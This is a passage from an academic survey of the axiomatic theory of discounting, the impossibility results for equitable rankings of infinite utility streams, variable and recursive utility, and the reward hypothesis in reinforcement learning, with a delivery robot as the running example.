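If s is larger than r, then x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does, plus infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. The stream y(r) has only one more 1 than x(r), but that 1 may fall at a date where x(s) has a 0. With r = 0.45 and s = 0.48, for instance, y(0.45) has its extra 1 at date 1, where x(0.48) has a 0 because 1/2 is larger than 0.48. The first fraction in the list between 0.45 and 0.48 is 5/11, at date 36. By anonymity, swapping the entries of y(0.45) at dates 1 and 36 leaves its value unchanged. Now x(0.48) has a 1 wherever the swapped stream does, and infinitely many more. By Pareto, W(y(0.45)) is smaller than W(x(0.48)).

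The same steps work for every pair, so the interval for r always lies entirely below the interval for s. Each interval contains a fraction, and no two intervals share one, so every real number between 0 and 1 would have a fraction of its own. But one can list the fractions in a sequence, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that one cannot list the real numbers this way. So W does not exist.

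The discounted sum avoids the contradiction because it isn't anonymous. With a discount of β = 0.9, moving a 1 from date 1 to date 36 cuts its value from 1 to about 0.025. The theorem also applies to every other return, because a return is a real number, so no combination of rewards and discounts can treat all dates alike and still count every one of them. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for endless streams is also real-valued, so a planner who wants both conditions must violate one of the four axioms on lotteries over such streams.

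### Rankings that exist but that nobody can write down

A ranking need not assign each future a number. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that some complete and transitive rankings satisfy both anonymity and Pareto. He starts with the pairs that these two properties rank on their own, where x is better than y if some reordering of finitely many entries of x is at least as high as y everywhere and higher somewhere. For example, (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) is better than (1, 0, 0, 0, …), because swapping its first two entries gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, …). This leaves many pairs unranked, including the alternating sequences (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …).

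Svensson then used a lemma, published by Edward Szpilrajn in 1930, that any partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. Roughly, one takes an unranked pair, ranks it either way, adds whatever follows by transitivity, and moves on to another pair. No single step creates a contradiction, but there are uncountably many pairs, and ranking them all requires the axiom of choice. This is the assumption that one can pick a member from each of infinitely many sets even when there is no rule for picking.

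Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that no proof could avoid this. For streams of 0s and 1s, he draws two streams z and w at random by tossing a fair coin for each date in each stream. He supposes that the ranking is measurable, meaning that the event z ≻ w has a well-defined probability. By anonymity, reordering finitely many dates never affects whether z ≻ w, so the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law implies that this event has probability 0 or 1. By symmetry w ≻ z has the same probability, and they can't both be certain, so both have probability 0. Two random streams are therefore almost surely equally good, and some fixed stream z* almost surely ties with a random z.

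Flipping the first entry of z gives another sequence of fair tosses, so the new stream also almost surely ties with z*, and hence with z. But it differs from z at exactly one date, so by Pareto one of the two is better. This contradiction shows that the ranking cannot be measurable.

Non-measurable sets cannot be proved to exist without the axiom of choice. In 1970 Robert Solovay built a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model satisfies the other standard axioms and a weaker choice axiom that is enough for nearly all of classical analysis. Svensson's rankings do not exist in it. Zame used a second model of Solovay's to show that, even with the full axiom of choice, no explicitly defined ranking can be proved to be complete and transitive and to satisfy both conditions.

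Zame also argued, wrongly, that under any such ranking almost all pairs of streams must be equally good. Michael Greinecker and Michael Nielsen refute this in a correction with the same title as his paper. They modify Svensson's construction slightly so that two streams tie only if one is a finite reordering of the other, and then almost every pair is strictly ranked. Zame had added two inner measures (sizes estimated from inside) as if they were probabilities, which works only for measurable sets. His other theorems still hold because they assume measurability in order to refute it.

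Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, published in final form in 2010, reached nearly the same conclusion without using probability. He turns an infinite set of dates n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … into two streams. One has 1s from n₁ up to just before n₂, from n₃ up to just before n₄, and so on, and the other has 1s in the blocks between. He then asks whether the ranking places the second stream above the first. For any complete ranking with the two properties, he shows that deleting some of the dates can always reverse the answer. Often it is enough to delete n₁, because the two streams then swap roles. So every infinite set of dates has infinite subsets that give different answers. A collection that splits the infinite sets in this way is called non-Ramsey, after the same Frank Ramsey who condemned discounting, and proving that one exists again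 requires the axiom of choice. Lauwers needs a weaker condition than full Pareto, since an improvement has to count only if it occurs at infinitely many dates.

Hermann Weyl compared this sort of existence proof to an announcement that a treasure exists, without its location. Lauwers adds that in this case nobody will ever describe the ranking explicitly.

Any rule that can be programmed, or written as a formula with sums and limits, defines a measurable ranking, so it must violate anonymity, violate Pareto or leave some pairs of streams unranked. The theorem covers all streams, however, and most streams have no finite description. A robot with finite memory in a deterministic building eventually repeats itself, so its stream becomes periodic, like (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). Explicit rules can rank all such streams and satisfy both anonymity and Pareto.

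### Four rules in use

Each of the rules below fails somewhere, and a short pair of streams is enough to show where.

| Rule | Test streams | Result | Anonymity | Pareto | Ranks every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, β = 0.9 | (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …) | 1 against 0.9 | no | yes | yes |
| Long-run average | (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 0, 0, …) | 0 against 0 | yes | no | no |
| Overtaking | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (½, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) | the lead changes at every date | yes | yes | no |
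| Limit of discounting | (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (½, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) | a tie | yes | yes | no |

With a discount factor of β = 0.9, swapping a benefit of 1 today with a benefit of 0 at the next date lowers the discounted sum by only 0.1. But the weights keep shrinking, so one benefit today outweighs 37,000 equal benefits a hundred dates later.

The long-run average, which Koopmans' sensitivity postulate rules out, has the opposite fault of ignoring even a million good days at the start if nothing good follows. It also leaves some pairs unranked because a stream's running average may never settle, as when the stream alternates between blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s, each twice as long as the last.

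The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in 1965, compares running totals and ranks x above y if x is ahead from some date on. Both conditions hold, because a finite reordering changes only finitely many running totals and a gain at one date raises every total from then on. In the test pair, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, … and ½, 1½, 1½, 2½, 2½, …. Neither stream stays ahead, so the criterion does not rank them. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) point out in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* that the same happens whenever the second stream's first entry is strictly between 0 and 1.

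Lauwers describes how one could fill the gaps with a free ultrafilter, which decides consistently, for every set of dates, whether that set or its complement counts, and gives no weight to any finite set. In the test pair one stream leads on the odd dates and the other on the even dates, so the ultrafilter would have to choose between odd and even. Nothing in the problem favours either choice, and nobody can write down a free ultrafilter. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no real-valued function preserves the rankings given by overtaking, whatever notion of closeness one uses. This can be seen from the streams x(r) and y(r). x(s) has infinitely many extra 1s against a single one for y(r), so x(s) overtakes y(r), and the intervals are disjoint as before.

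Overtaking places (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), which looks like a kind of impatience. Several economists have wanted a stronger anonymity that makes the two streams equal, but a transitive ranking that does so must violate stationarity or Pareto. Let u be the first stream, so that the second is 0·u, which is u delayed by one date. If u ~ 0·u, then stationarity gives 0·u ~ 0·0·u, and transitivity gives u ~ 0·0·u. But 0·0·u is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …), which is u without its first 1, so Pareto requires u to be strictly better.

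### Letting the discount approach 1

Mathematicians who study games and sequential decisions have long handled such cases by comparing discounted sums as β rises towards 1. David Blackwell's 1962 version ranks one policy above another if its discounted sum is higher for every β close enough to 1. As Zame states it for streams, the same rule favours earlier benefits, although he lists it among those that treat all dates equally. The stream (1, 0, 0, …) has a discounted sum of 1 and (0, 1, 0, …) has one of β, so the first ranks higher at every β below 1.

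Jonsson and Voorneveld removed this remaining impatience by considering only the limit as β approaches 1. Under their rule, x is at least as good as y if the discounted sum of the differences xₜ − yₜ has a lower limit of at least 0. The lower limit is the ordinary limit if the sum settles, and otherwise the lowest value it keeps coming close to. The discounted sums of the two single benefits differ by 1 − β, which shrinks to 0, so they tie.

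For the pair that overtaking could not rank, write the second stream as c·u, with u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …). The differences are 1 − c, −1, 1, −1, …, and their discounted sum is

1/(1 + β) − c,

which approaches ½ − c. So u is better if c is below ½, worse if c is above ½, and equally good at exactly ½. That is also the average of u, and it illustrates what Jonsson and Voorneveld call the compensation principle: delaying a stream by one date is fair if the date put in front receives the stream's long-run average.

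The compensation principle for periodic streams follows from familiar conditions. Let u = (a, b, a, b, …) and suppose that c·u ~ u. By stationarity c·c·u ~ c·u, and so c·c·u ~ u. These two streams differ only at the first two dates, where one has c, c and the other a, b. If streams that differ at finitely many dates are compared by their totals, then 2c = a + b, and c is the average of a and b. This way of comparing them follows from Pareto, anonymity and additivity, the condition that adding the same stream to both sides never changes a ranking. Jonsson and Voorneveld also prove a converse. Pareto, additivity and the compensation principle together determine the ranking of every pair whose difference either has a finite sum or becomes periodic, and that ranking always agrees with their limit rule. This covers any two streams that the repeating robot could produce.

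The limit rule ranks every pair of streams that overtaking ranks and never reverses the order, though it sometimes replaces a strict preference with a tie. The stream (½, ¼, ⅛, …) has a larger running total than (0, ½, ¼, ⅛, …) at every date, so overtaking ranks it higher. Both sum to 1, so the limit rule ranks them equally. Overtaking therefore slightly favours earlier dates, even though it satisfies anonymity, which only covers finite swaps.

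The theorems of Zame and Lauwers imply that the limit rule must also leave some pairs of streams unranked, and Jonsson and Voorneveld give an example. Let a be the stream that is 0 from date k! to date 2k! − 1 for every k, and 1 otherwise. The blocks of 0s and 1s grow so quickly that, as β approaches 1, the discounted average of a (its discounted sum multiplied by 1 − β) keeps swinging between ¾ and 1. This average is exactly the discounted sum of the stream of changes in a, where each entry is the value of a minus its previous value, starting from 0. The difference between that sum and a single benefit of 0.9 at date 1 therefore keeps changing sign, so the limit rule cannot rank the two streams, though such a pair is unlikely to arise in practice.

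### Is some impatience worth accepting?

The remaining argument for discounting is that it ranks all streams, using a single number that responds smoothly to small changes. Smoothness matters when, for example, one stream gives utility 1 for a million dates and 0 for ever after, while another gives 0 for a million dates and a billionth of a unit for ever after. Overtaking ranks the second stream higher, since its running total passes one million after about 10¹⁵ further dates. If the billionth is replaced by 0, the ranking reverses. A learner that estimates utilities from data cannot rule out an error of that size, so it can't know which stream is better. A planner who follows the overtaking rule would also deprive the first million generations of all utility for a permanent gain that none of their descendants could notice, whereas a planner who discounts with β = 0.99 would not. This is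 a serious ethical objection to equal treatment, as well as a practical one.

Those who side with Ramsey can reply that completeness and continuity are desirable in a ranking, while equal regard for people is an obligation. A planner who cannot compare two strange streams has lost little if she never has to choose between them. Koopmans himself seems to have had some sympathy with this view. *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* notes that his writings of 1964 and 1972 show him quite uncomfortable with his own axiomatic case for discounting.

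How close to 1 a discount factor must be to serve as a compromise depends on the streams being compared. With β = 0.999, half a unit today is still preferred to a whole unit at date 694 or later. Every β below 1 has such a date, and it may come too soon for a planner concerned with distant generations.

A planner can also discount because the stream might end, without favouring the near. Suppose that after each date the stream ends for good with probability 1 − β, because the robot breaks down or the society dies out. Every stream is then finite with probability 1, so its undiscounted sum exists. A benefit at date t counts only if the stream lasts that long, which has probability βᵗ⁻¹, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. Here β is the probability that the stream continues from one date to the next, so the planner has to justify its value with evidence about survival.

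## Preferences over risky futures and variable discounting (1968–2013)

The chance that a stream ends need not be the same at every date. Suppose that the delivery robot runs at some speed a between 0 and 1 each day, does a units of work, and then breaks down for good with probability 0.1 + 0.4a. It survives the day with probability γ(a) = 0.9 − 0.4a, so the total work to expect from it is

U(a·x) = a + γ(a)U(x),

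where x is the sequence of speeds planned for the days that follow. Each unit of expected future work counts for 0.9 if the robot idles today and for only 0.5 if it runs at full speed. Economists arrived at formulas of this kind without any breakdowns, first as an assumption about impatience and later as a theorem about preferences between gambles.

### Impatience that depends on consumption

In 1968 Hirofumi Uzawa proposed that a household's discount rate at each moment should depend on how well it is living at that moment. He worked in continuous time. In discrete periods his idea gives

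U(x) = u(x₁) + γ(x₁)u(x₂) + γ(x₁)γ(x₂)u(x₃) + …,

so the weight on the third period is γ(x₁)γ(x₂) where Samuelson had β².

Uzawa assumed that impatience rises with the standard of living. This removes one oddity of a constant discount, under which a consumer saves or borrows without limit unless the interest rate exactly matches her impatience. A household with a constant stream of a needs 1/γ(a) units tomorrow to make up for giving up one unit today. If it has the robot's γ and the interest rate is 25 per cent, it saves while 1/γ(a) is below 1.25, grows richer and less patient, and settles at a = 0.25.

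*Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1983) follows Uzawa in assuming that people become less patient as they get richer, though many would expect the opposite. Epstein thought the two assumptions equally reasonable in advance and chose Uzawa's for convenience, because the opposite one generally leaves a growing economy with several steady states, some of them unstable. In one of his examples, a planner invests capital that returns between two and three times its amount each period, at random. From any sufficiently large initial stock, the amount invested ends up fluctuating between 1 and 2. With a constant discount and returns proportional to capital, by contrast, the stock generally drifts towards zero or infinity.

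### How gambles make the formula linear

Koopmans' recursive form, U(a·x) = V(u(a), U(x)), puts hardly any restriction on V, because every increasing transformation of U ranks certain streams in the same order. Epstein removed that freedom by ranking lotteries over endless streams. Write a·A for consumption a today, for certain, followed by the lottery A. His conditions are:

- *Sensitivity*: some stream is better than some other stream.
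- *Stationarity*: for one particular level of consumption c, c·A ≽ c·B if and only if A ≽ B.
- *Risk independence*: the ranking of a·A against a·B is the same for every a.
- *Expected utility*: the ranking has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility U, and U is continuous.

The second and third conditions together mean that a·A ≽ a·B if and only if A ≽ B, whatever a is.

Now fix a, and let W(x) = U(a·x) be the utility of getting x one period late, after a. The expected value of U ranks the lotteries A and B. The expected value of W ranks a·A and a·B, which is the same ranking. So U and W are two utilities for a single ranking of lotteries, and such utilities can differ only by a shift and a positive change of scale. Call the shift u(a) and the scale γ(a). Then

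U(a·x) = u(a) + γ(a)U(x), with γ(a) > 0.

Both numbers carry the label a because W was built from that a, and nothing so far makes them equal for different first periods.

The robot example shows why the relation has to be a straight line. The robot's best stream, full speed every day, is worth 2, and its worst, idling for ever, is worth 0. A stream x worth 1.2 is therefore as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. If a day at full speed is added before each stream, the best and worst are worth 2 and 1. By the conditions above, 1·x must be as good as the same gamble between these delayed streams, so it is worth 1.6, again 60 per cent of the way from worst to best. If the relation were curved, delaying the streams by a day would change x's relative position between them, and the designer's break-even gamble would change too.

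Richard Meyer derived a similar recursion in 1976, in a chapter on preferences over time. Pitis later obtained it for reinforcement learning, with states and actions in place of consumption.

### Why the discount stays below 1

Putting the same consumption level a in front of two streams multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(a). If γ(a) were above 1, doing this repeatedly would make the difference grow without limit. But Epstein's U is bounded because it is continuous and consumption has a fixed maximum. Therefore γ(a) ≤ 1.

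A further step rules out γ(a) = 1. As in Koopmans' case, the utility R(a) of the constant stream (a, a, a, …) satisfies R(a) = u(a) + γ(a)R(a). If γ(a) = 1, then u(a) = 0, so putting any finite number of periods of a in front of a stream leaves its utility unchanged. As that number grows, the resulting stream approaches (a, a, a, …) date by date. By continuity, every stream is then as good as (a, a, a, …), which contradicts sensitivity.

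The impatience does not come only from using a form of continuity that neglects the distant future. Epstein showed that the result also holds when closeness is measured by the largest gap in any period, as in Koopmans's work, provided that U is bounded and that, for each a, putting a in front makes a difference to at least one stream.

His conclusion is stronger than Koopmans', who had found impatience only for some kinds of streams. Swapping the first two periods of any stream that begins a, b, x costs

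U(a·b·x) − U(b·a·x) = (1 − γ(a))(1 − γ(b))(R(a) − R(b)),

so the person always wants the level she would rather have for ever to come first. Epstein took this as a demonstration of the common view that uncertainty strengthens the case for discounting. It does so in an unusual sense. Nobody in the proof is afraid that the future will fail to arrive; the person only has to be able to rank gambles, which forces V to be linear, and then a bounded U does the rest. Anyone who doubts that utility over endless streams must be bounded, as Pitis does, can keep the linear form and allow some γ(a) above 1.

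Discounting also shows up directly in a choice between two gambles. Suppose stream y is better than stream z. The first gamble uses a fair coin to give either y now or z after a delay of a. The second uses a fair coin to give either z now or y after the same delay. A person prefers the first gamble, where the better stream is not delayed, exactly when γ(a) is below 1.

### The robot's numbers

The value of a constant speed follows from R(a) = a + γ(a)R(a), which gives R(a) = a/(0.1 + 0.4a).

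| Speed a | γ(a) | Value of a for ever | Extra needed tomorrow to give up 1 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.67 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 100% |

Doubling the speed from 0.5 to 1 adds only a fifth to the total. With a constant discount it would double it.

A variable discount also makes the agent care how good and bad days are combined. Compare two gambles on the first two days, with idling afterwards. In the first, a fair coin decides between (1, 1) and (0, 0), and in the second, between (1, 0) and (0, 1). In both gambles, each day has an even chance of being a full-speed day. The first gamble is worth (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75 and the second (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. Under a constant discount the two are always equally good, and Epstein points out that additive utility implies this indifference for every agent. A designer who strongly wants to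 avoid two bad days in a row therefore has a reason other than impatience to reject a constant discount.

The zero of the reward matters too. The preferences fix γ completely, but shifting U by a constant k changes u(a) by k(1 − γ(a)), which varies with a. Adding the same number to every reward is harmless over an endless horizon with a constant discount, but here it can change which action is best. If every day earns an extra 1, idling for ever is worth 1/0.1 = 10 and full speed for ever is worth 2/0.5 = 4. Idling becomes the better choice because it keeps the robot in working order for longer on average, so the robot collects the extra reward on more days.

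### What makes the discount constant

Epstein showed that γ is constant if preferences also satisfy one more condition: the ranking of lotteries over the first two periods, followed by a deterministic stream y, is the same for every y. This is Koopmans' extended independence applied to lotteries.

The robot violates it even when no chance is involved, just as the lifetime example violated Koopmans' version. Starting with speeds 0.75 then 0 is better than starting with 0.25 then 0.75 if the later days are worth more than 1.67, and worse if they are worth less.

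Epstein proved the result with Gorman's theorem, but the argument about two utilities for one ranking works again and is shorter. Let the first two periods be a and b, and write P = u(a) + γ(a)u(b) and Q = γ(a)γ(b), so that the whole stream is worth P + QF. Choose two continuations with different values F and G. By the new condition they lead to the same ranking of lotteries over a and b, hence

P + QG = α + κ(P + QF)

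for some constants α and κ. If κ = 1, then P cancels and Q has to be the same for all a and b, which makes γ constant. If κ is not 1, then P is a linear function of Q. Working this out for all a and b leaves only two possibilities: γ is constant, or u(a) = n(1 − γ(a)) for some number n. In the second case

U(a·x) − n = γ(a)(U(x) − n),

and over an endless stream the repeated multiplication shrinks the difference to 0. Every stream is then worth n, which sensitivity forbids. Over a finite number of periods the second case is a perfectly good utility, a product of factors where the usual one is a sum. Epstein notes that the endless horizon removes it.

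A much weaker condition would not be enough. Suppose we require only that the ranking of gambles on the first period alone stay the same whatever follows. The robot meets this requirement, since U(a·x) = a(1 − 0.4U(x)) + 0.9U(x) always increases linearly in a, but its discount still varies.

Later work extended the subject to choices without given probabilities. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (2019) derives a constant discount for such choices and identifies the axiom that several economists drop to let the discount depend on consumption. Kochov (2015), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, represents all the stationary preferences in a setting with chance. He remarks that variable discounting and a dislike of unknown odds lead to many of the same predictions about choices over time, so savings behaviour alone may not distinguish them.

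### Policies without numbers, and utilities with a memory

Operations researchers approached the problem through the agent's choice of policy. Matthew Sobel's *Ordinal dynamic programming* (1975) used only a ranking of policies. Sobel assumed dynamic consistency and what he called countable transitivity, which Pitis compares to a mild form of impatience. Roughly, if each policy in an infinite sequence is at least as good as the one before, the policy the sequence approaches is at least as good as the first.

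These conditions imply that an agent with an optimal policy also has one that uses the same rule at every step. Let f be the rule that the optimal policy uses for its first step. After that step, restarting the optimal policy is at least as good as continuing it. By dynamic consistency, using f once and then the whole optimal policy is therefore at least as good as the optimal policy itself. By induction, the same is true of using f n times and then the optimal policy, for every n. By countable transitivity, using f forever is also at least as good as the optimal policy, and so is optimal.

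The last step can fail for ordinary goals. If a designer wants one delivery and does not care when it happens, charging once before delivering is optimal. Charging a hundred times before delivering is equally good, but charging forever is useless to her.

In 1977, David Kreps studied Markov decision processes whose utility may depend on the complete history. As Bäuerle and Rieder describe this line of work, some stationarity can be recovered if the agent keeps a summary of the past along with the current state. For example, if a designer wants a robot to make at least two deliveries in a shift, the summary need only record whether the robot has made none, one, or at least two. An agent with Epstein's utility needs no summary. After any opening, the utility of a continuation x is a constant plus a positive multiple of U(x), where the constant and the multiple may depend on the opening but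 not on x, so the opening never affects which continuation is best.

Stratton Jaquette's articles of 1973 and 1976 dealt with finite Markov decision processes, the first comparing policies by the moments of their discounted return and the second by its expected exponential utility, −exp(−λR), where a larger λ means more aversion to risk. Since R = r + βR′, with R′ the return from the next step on,

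−exp(−λR) = exp(−λr) × (−exp(−λβR′)).

After each step, the agent behaves as if its λ had been multiplied by β. With λ = 0.3 and β = ½, in the first two periods it prefers a sure reward of 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0, but from the third period on it prefers the gamble. The agent always follows its plan, but its preference between the same two options changes with the date. This violates Epstein's stationarity and means that the agent's summary of the past has to include the date.

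### Caring when the coin lands

Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the stream from tomorrow on is worth 0 or 2, and today is the same either way. Every history has the same probability whether the toss happens today or tomorrow, so every utility over histories, and therefore every reward function, gives the two timings the same value.

In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus built a theory for people who care when they learn an outcome. They ranked *temporal lotteries*, which specify when each uncertainty is resolved as well as the probabilities. The preferences obey expected utility for tosses held at any one date and are consistent from one date to the next. Utility today is an increasing function V of today's payoff and tomorrow's expected utility, m. If today's payoff is fixed and a fair coin decides whether tomorrow's utility is 0 or 2, tossing the coin tomorrow gives V(1), and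 tossing it today gives the average of V(0) and V(2). If V(m) = m², these values are 1 and 2, so the person wants to know early. If V(m) = √m, they are 1 and about 0.71, so she would rather wait. She is indifferent to the timing of all such tosses only if V is linear in m.

The derivation of the linear form fails here because Kreps and Porteus dropped the assumption that one may multiply out the probabilities of a lottery over lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suspected that this assumption had a deeper significance. Epstein relied on it when he treated a toss today between a·x and a·y as the same thing as a followed by a toss between x and y, because both give the same probabilities over streams. Without it, V(a, ·) only has to put tomorrow's lotteries in the right order.

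Ordinary expected utility accounts for the value of early news when someone can act on it. If the designer hears tonight that the lift will be out of order tomorrow, she can reschedule the deliveries and so bring about different histories. The theory above is needed when the news changes nothing that anyone does, as with a person who finds waiting unpleasant.

*Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extended the preferences to strategies in decision problems with a finite horizon, where one can still work backwards from the last date. Macroeconomists took up such curved functions, and *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists* (Backus, Routledge and Zin, 2004) is a user's guide to them. They are attractive partly because they separate a person's dislike of gambles from her dislike of uneven streams. In the discounted expected sum, the curvature of u determines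 both, though there is no obvious reason why the two should match.

According to Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019), in *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, no existing model of preferences over time in general combines time consistency, indifference to when uncertainty is resolved, and separate attitudes to time and risk. They find conditions under which all three hold together when someone divides wealth between consumption and investments. Pope and Selten (2010) call temporal lotteries a path-breaking idea but reject the generalization of expected utility that Kreps and Porteus built on them. In Pope and Selten's example, someone must decide at time 0 whether to accept a business opportunity that brings a gain or a loss at time 10. Expected utility over outcomes leaves out the ten periods in between, when the owner does not know whether she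 can afford anything.

### Does discounting imply risk neutrality?

Sobel returned to this subject decades later and, according to the preface to *Tutorials in Operations Research* (2010), found the logical representations of time and risk contradictory. In 2013 he published "Discounting axioms imply risk neutrality." Taken literally, the title would conflict with common behavior, since most people who discount money also insure their houses, which is risk-averse.

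His axioms concern a person's ranking of random streams of quantities, which can be added and subtracted like numbers. The three familiar axioms are that the ranking is complete and transitive, that it is continuous, and that the person is not indifferent between all streams. The fourth, *decomposition*, relates the comparison of X with Y to the comparison of X − Y with receiving nothing. He showed that these four axioms imply unique discount factors such that the person compares random streams by their random present values. If she also has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, it must be linear.

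A simple case shows where the linearity comes from. Assume that X ≽ Y exactly when X − Y ≽ 0. Then adding the same Z to both sides never changes a ranking, because the difference stays the same. Let X pay 100 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and let Y pay the reverse. An expected-utility maximizer finds X and Y equally good. Suppose she prefers each of them to a sure 50. Adding Y to both sides of X ≻ 50 gives 100 ≻ 50 + Y, since X + Y is always 100. But adding 50 to both sides of Y ≻ 50 gives 50 + Y ≻ 100, a contradiction. Preferring the sure 50 leads to a contradiction in the same way. She must therefore be indifferent between either gamble and the sure 50, as risk neutrality requires.

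The strong premise is that a person values an additional prospect independently of what she already has. Someone who insures her house violates it, because the policy is worth more to her when she owns a house that may burn down. Alexander and Sobel, in *Preferences, Risk Neutrality and Risk-Sensitive Mdps* (2024), narrowed the claim by showing that the four axioms yield a utility that is a weakly increasing function of a linear one, and that the utility can be linear if and only if the converse of decomposition also holds. Consider a planner who ranks random streams by their expected present value but treats all values above 100 as equally good. If X − Y is at least as good as nothing, its expected present value is not negative, so she finds X at least as good as Y. But she is indifferent between a sure 150 and a sure 200, although a sure loss of 50 is worse than nothing, so the converse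 fails. She discounts without being risk neutral, since she finds an even chance of 0 or 400 no better than a sure 100. Unlike the person who insures her house, she still ranks streams by their expectation when it is below 100.

How restrictive linearity is also depends on what the quantities are. If they are sums of money, linearity rules out ordinary risk aversion. If they are rewards that already express how much each event matters to the designer, linearity only restates that she ranks lotteries by expected return. An agent that maximizes an expected discounted sum of rewards is risk-neutral in reward by construction, but it can be as risk-averse about money, energy or breakages as the reward function makes it.

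## Sutton's reward hypothesis and its competing readings (2004–2021)

Koopmans and Epstein derived a sum from preferences, whereas reinforcement learning researchers started from the sum because a program can learn from one number per step. In 2004 Richard Sutton stated on a web page what this practice assumes about goals, proposing that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number.

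Sutton's textbook with Andrew Barto repeats the sentence in its chapter on Markov decision processes. Its historical notes credit the hypothesis to Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, and Bowling and colleagues put both men's names under the sentence in their conference slides. Littman published his own account, *The reward hypothesis*, in 2017. *Markov Decision Processes* (Bochman, 2022) summarizes a lecture he gave on the subject for an online course. In it, Littman adapts the proverb about fish, saying that programming gives the machine a fish, supervised learning teaches it to fish, and reinforcement learning gives it a need for fish and leaves the rest to the machine. He also cautions that a sum of rewards may not capture an aversion to risk or a wish for varied behaviour, and that good people do not pursue one goal single-mindedly. Csaba Szepesvári added in 2020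 that a goal with a separate limit, such as a cap on average breakages, generally doesn't reduce to one reward.

Despite such doubts, the hypothesis became part of the field's foundations, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of the three. Much of its appeal comes from a definition by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton uses this definition in a discussion that AIhub published. If McCarthy is right and every goal amounts to maximizing a sum of rewards, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

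In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues claimed that maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that researchers study as intelligence, such as perception and language. This claim is about what a learner will come to do, whereas Sutton's hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, so either could be true without the other.

### What counts as a goal

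The designer of the delivery robot could state her goal as a set of acceptable policies (possibly just one), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study all three in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*.

These place very different demands on a reward function. Suppose that the robot distinguishes three battery levels and has two actions. It then has 2³ = 8 policies that choose one action for each level. The designer has eight options if she only names the best policy, but 40,320 if she ranks them all without ties. A reward that depends on the battery level and the action consists of only six numbers, and each policy's value is a weighted sum of them. Eight such sums cannot come out in every possible order, so some rankings have no reward function that produces them. Abel and colleagues give examples with only two states.

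Defining a goal as a policy also ties it to one environment. "Turn left at the lift" may be a fine policy in one building and useless in the next, whereas "the parcel reaches the right desk" describes a history in either. Bowling and colleagues further object that if the goal is a policy, achieving it just means carrying out that policy, which leaves little for McCarthy's "computational part" to compute.

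A designer may still care how the robot behaves as well as what it achieves. Histories record every action, so they cover most of this. They do not record how the robot made a choice, such as whether it used a fair lottery to decide which of two people got the last parcel.

### Who computes the reward

"Received" could mean that the agent can compute the reward from its own observations and actions, or that someone else observes what happens and sends the agent a number. Bowling and colleagues call these cases subjective and objective goals, respectively. "Objective" here means that the goal belongs to a designer, whose observations may differ from the agent's, not that the goal is impartial.

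Suppose the robot's camera shows a parcel on a desk but not whose desk it is. The designer wants to give a reward of 1 for the right desk and 0 for the wrong one. The robot's observations are the same in both cases, so no function of them can produce both rewards. No reward expresses this goal under the subjective reading, but a simple one does under the objective reading, because the designer can wait for the recipient to phone and then send the reward of 1.

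In reinforcement learning, the agent's boundary is the limit of its control. A reward that the agent cannot change at will therefore comes from outside the agent, even if a chip inside the robot computes it.

One could try to remove the distinction by counting the designer's signal among the robot's observations, which makes every reward computable from them but turns the goal into a ranking of signal histories. A history in which a faulty phone line sends a stream of 1s then ranks as high as one in which every parcel reaches the right desk, which the designer does not want. Under the objective reading, the goal is still for the parcels to reach the right desks.

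### Which sum

Reinforcement learning has several ways of adding up rewards. In an episodic task, such as a game of chess, the interaction ends and the return is the plain total. In a continuing task it goes on without end, and researchers usually either discount the rewards or take their long-run average. The choice can decide which plan is best:

| Plan | Rewards | Total over a ten-step episode | Discounted sum, β = ½ | Long-run average |
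|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 once, then 0 for ever | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 for ten steps, then 0 for ever | 10 | 1.998 | 0 |
| C | 0 for ten steps, then 2 for ever | 0 | 0.004 | 2 |

Each column has a different winner, so a reward signal does not define a goal until someone has also chosen the sum.

Littman's lecture includes two common ways of rewarding an agent for reaching a goal, and these show the same dependence. A robot that has to leave a maze can receive 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, or −1 for every step until it is out. Without discounting, the exit reward does not favour faster routes, since leaving after ten steps and leaving after a thousand are both worth 1. The step penalty does, with totals of −10 and −1,000, but it fails if the robot can get stuck for good. A route with a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck and one with a 50 per cent chance both have an expected total of minus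 infinity under the step penalty, compared with 0.99 and 0.5 under the exit reward.

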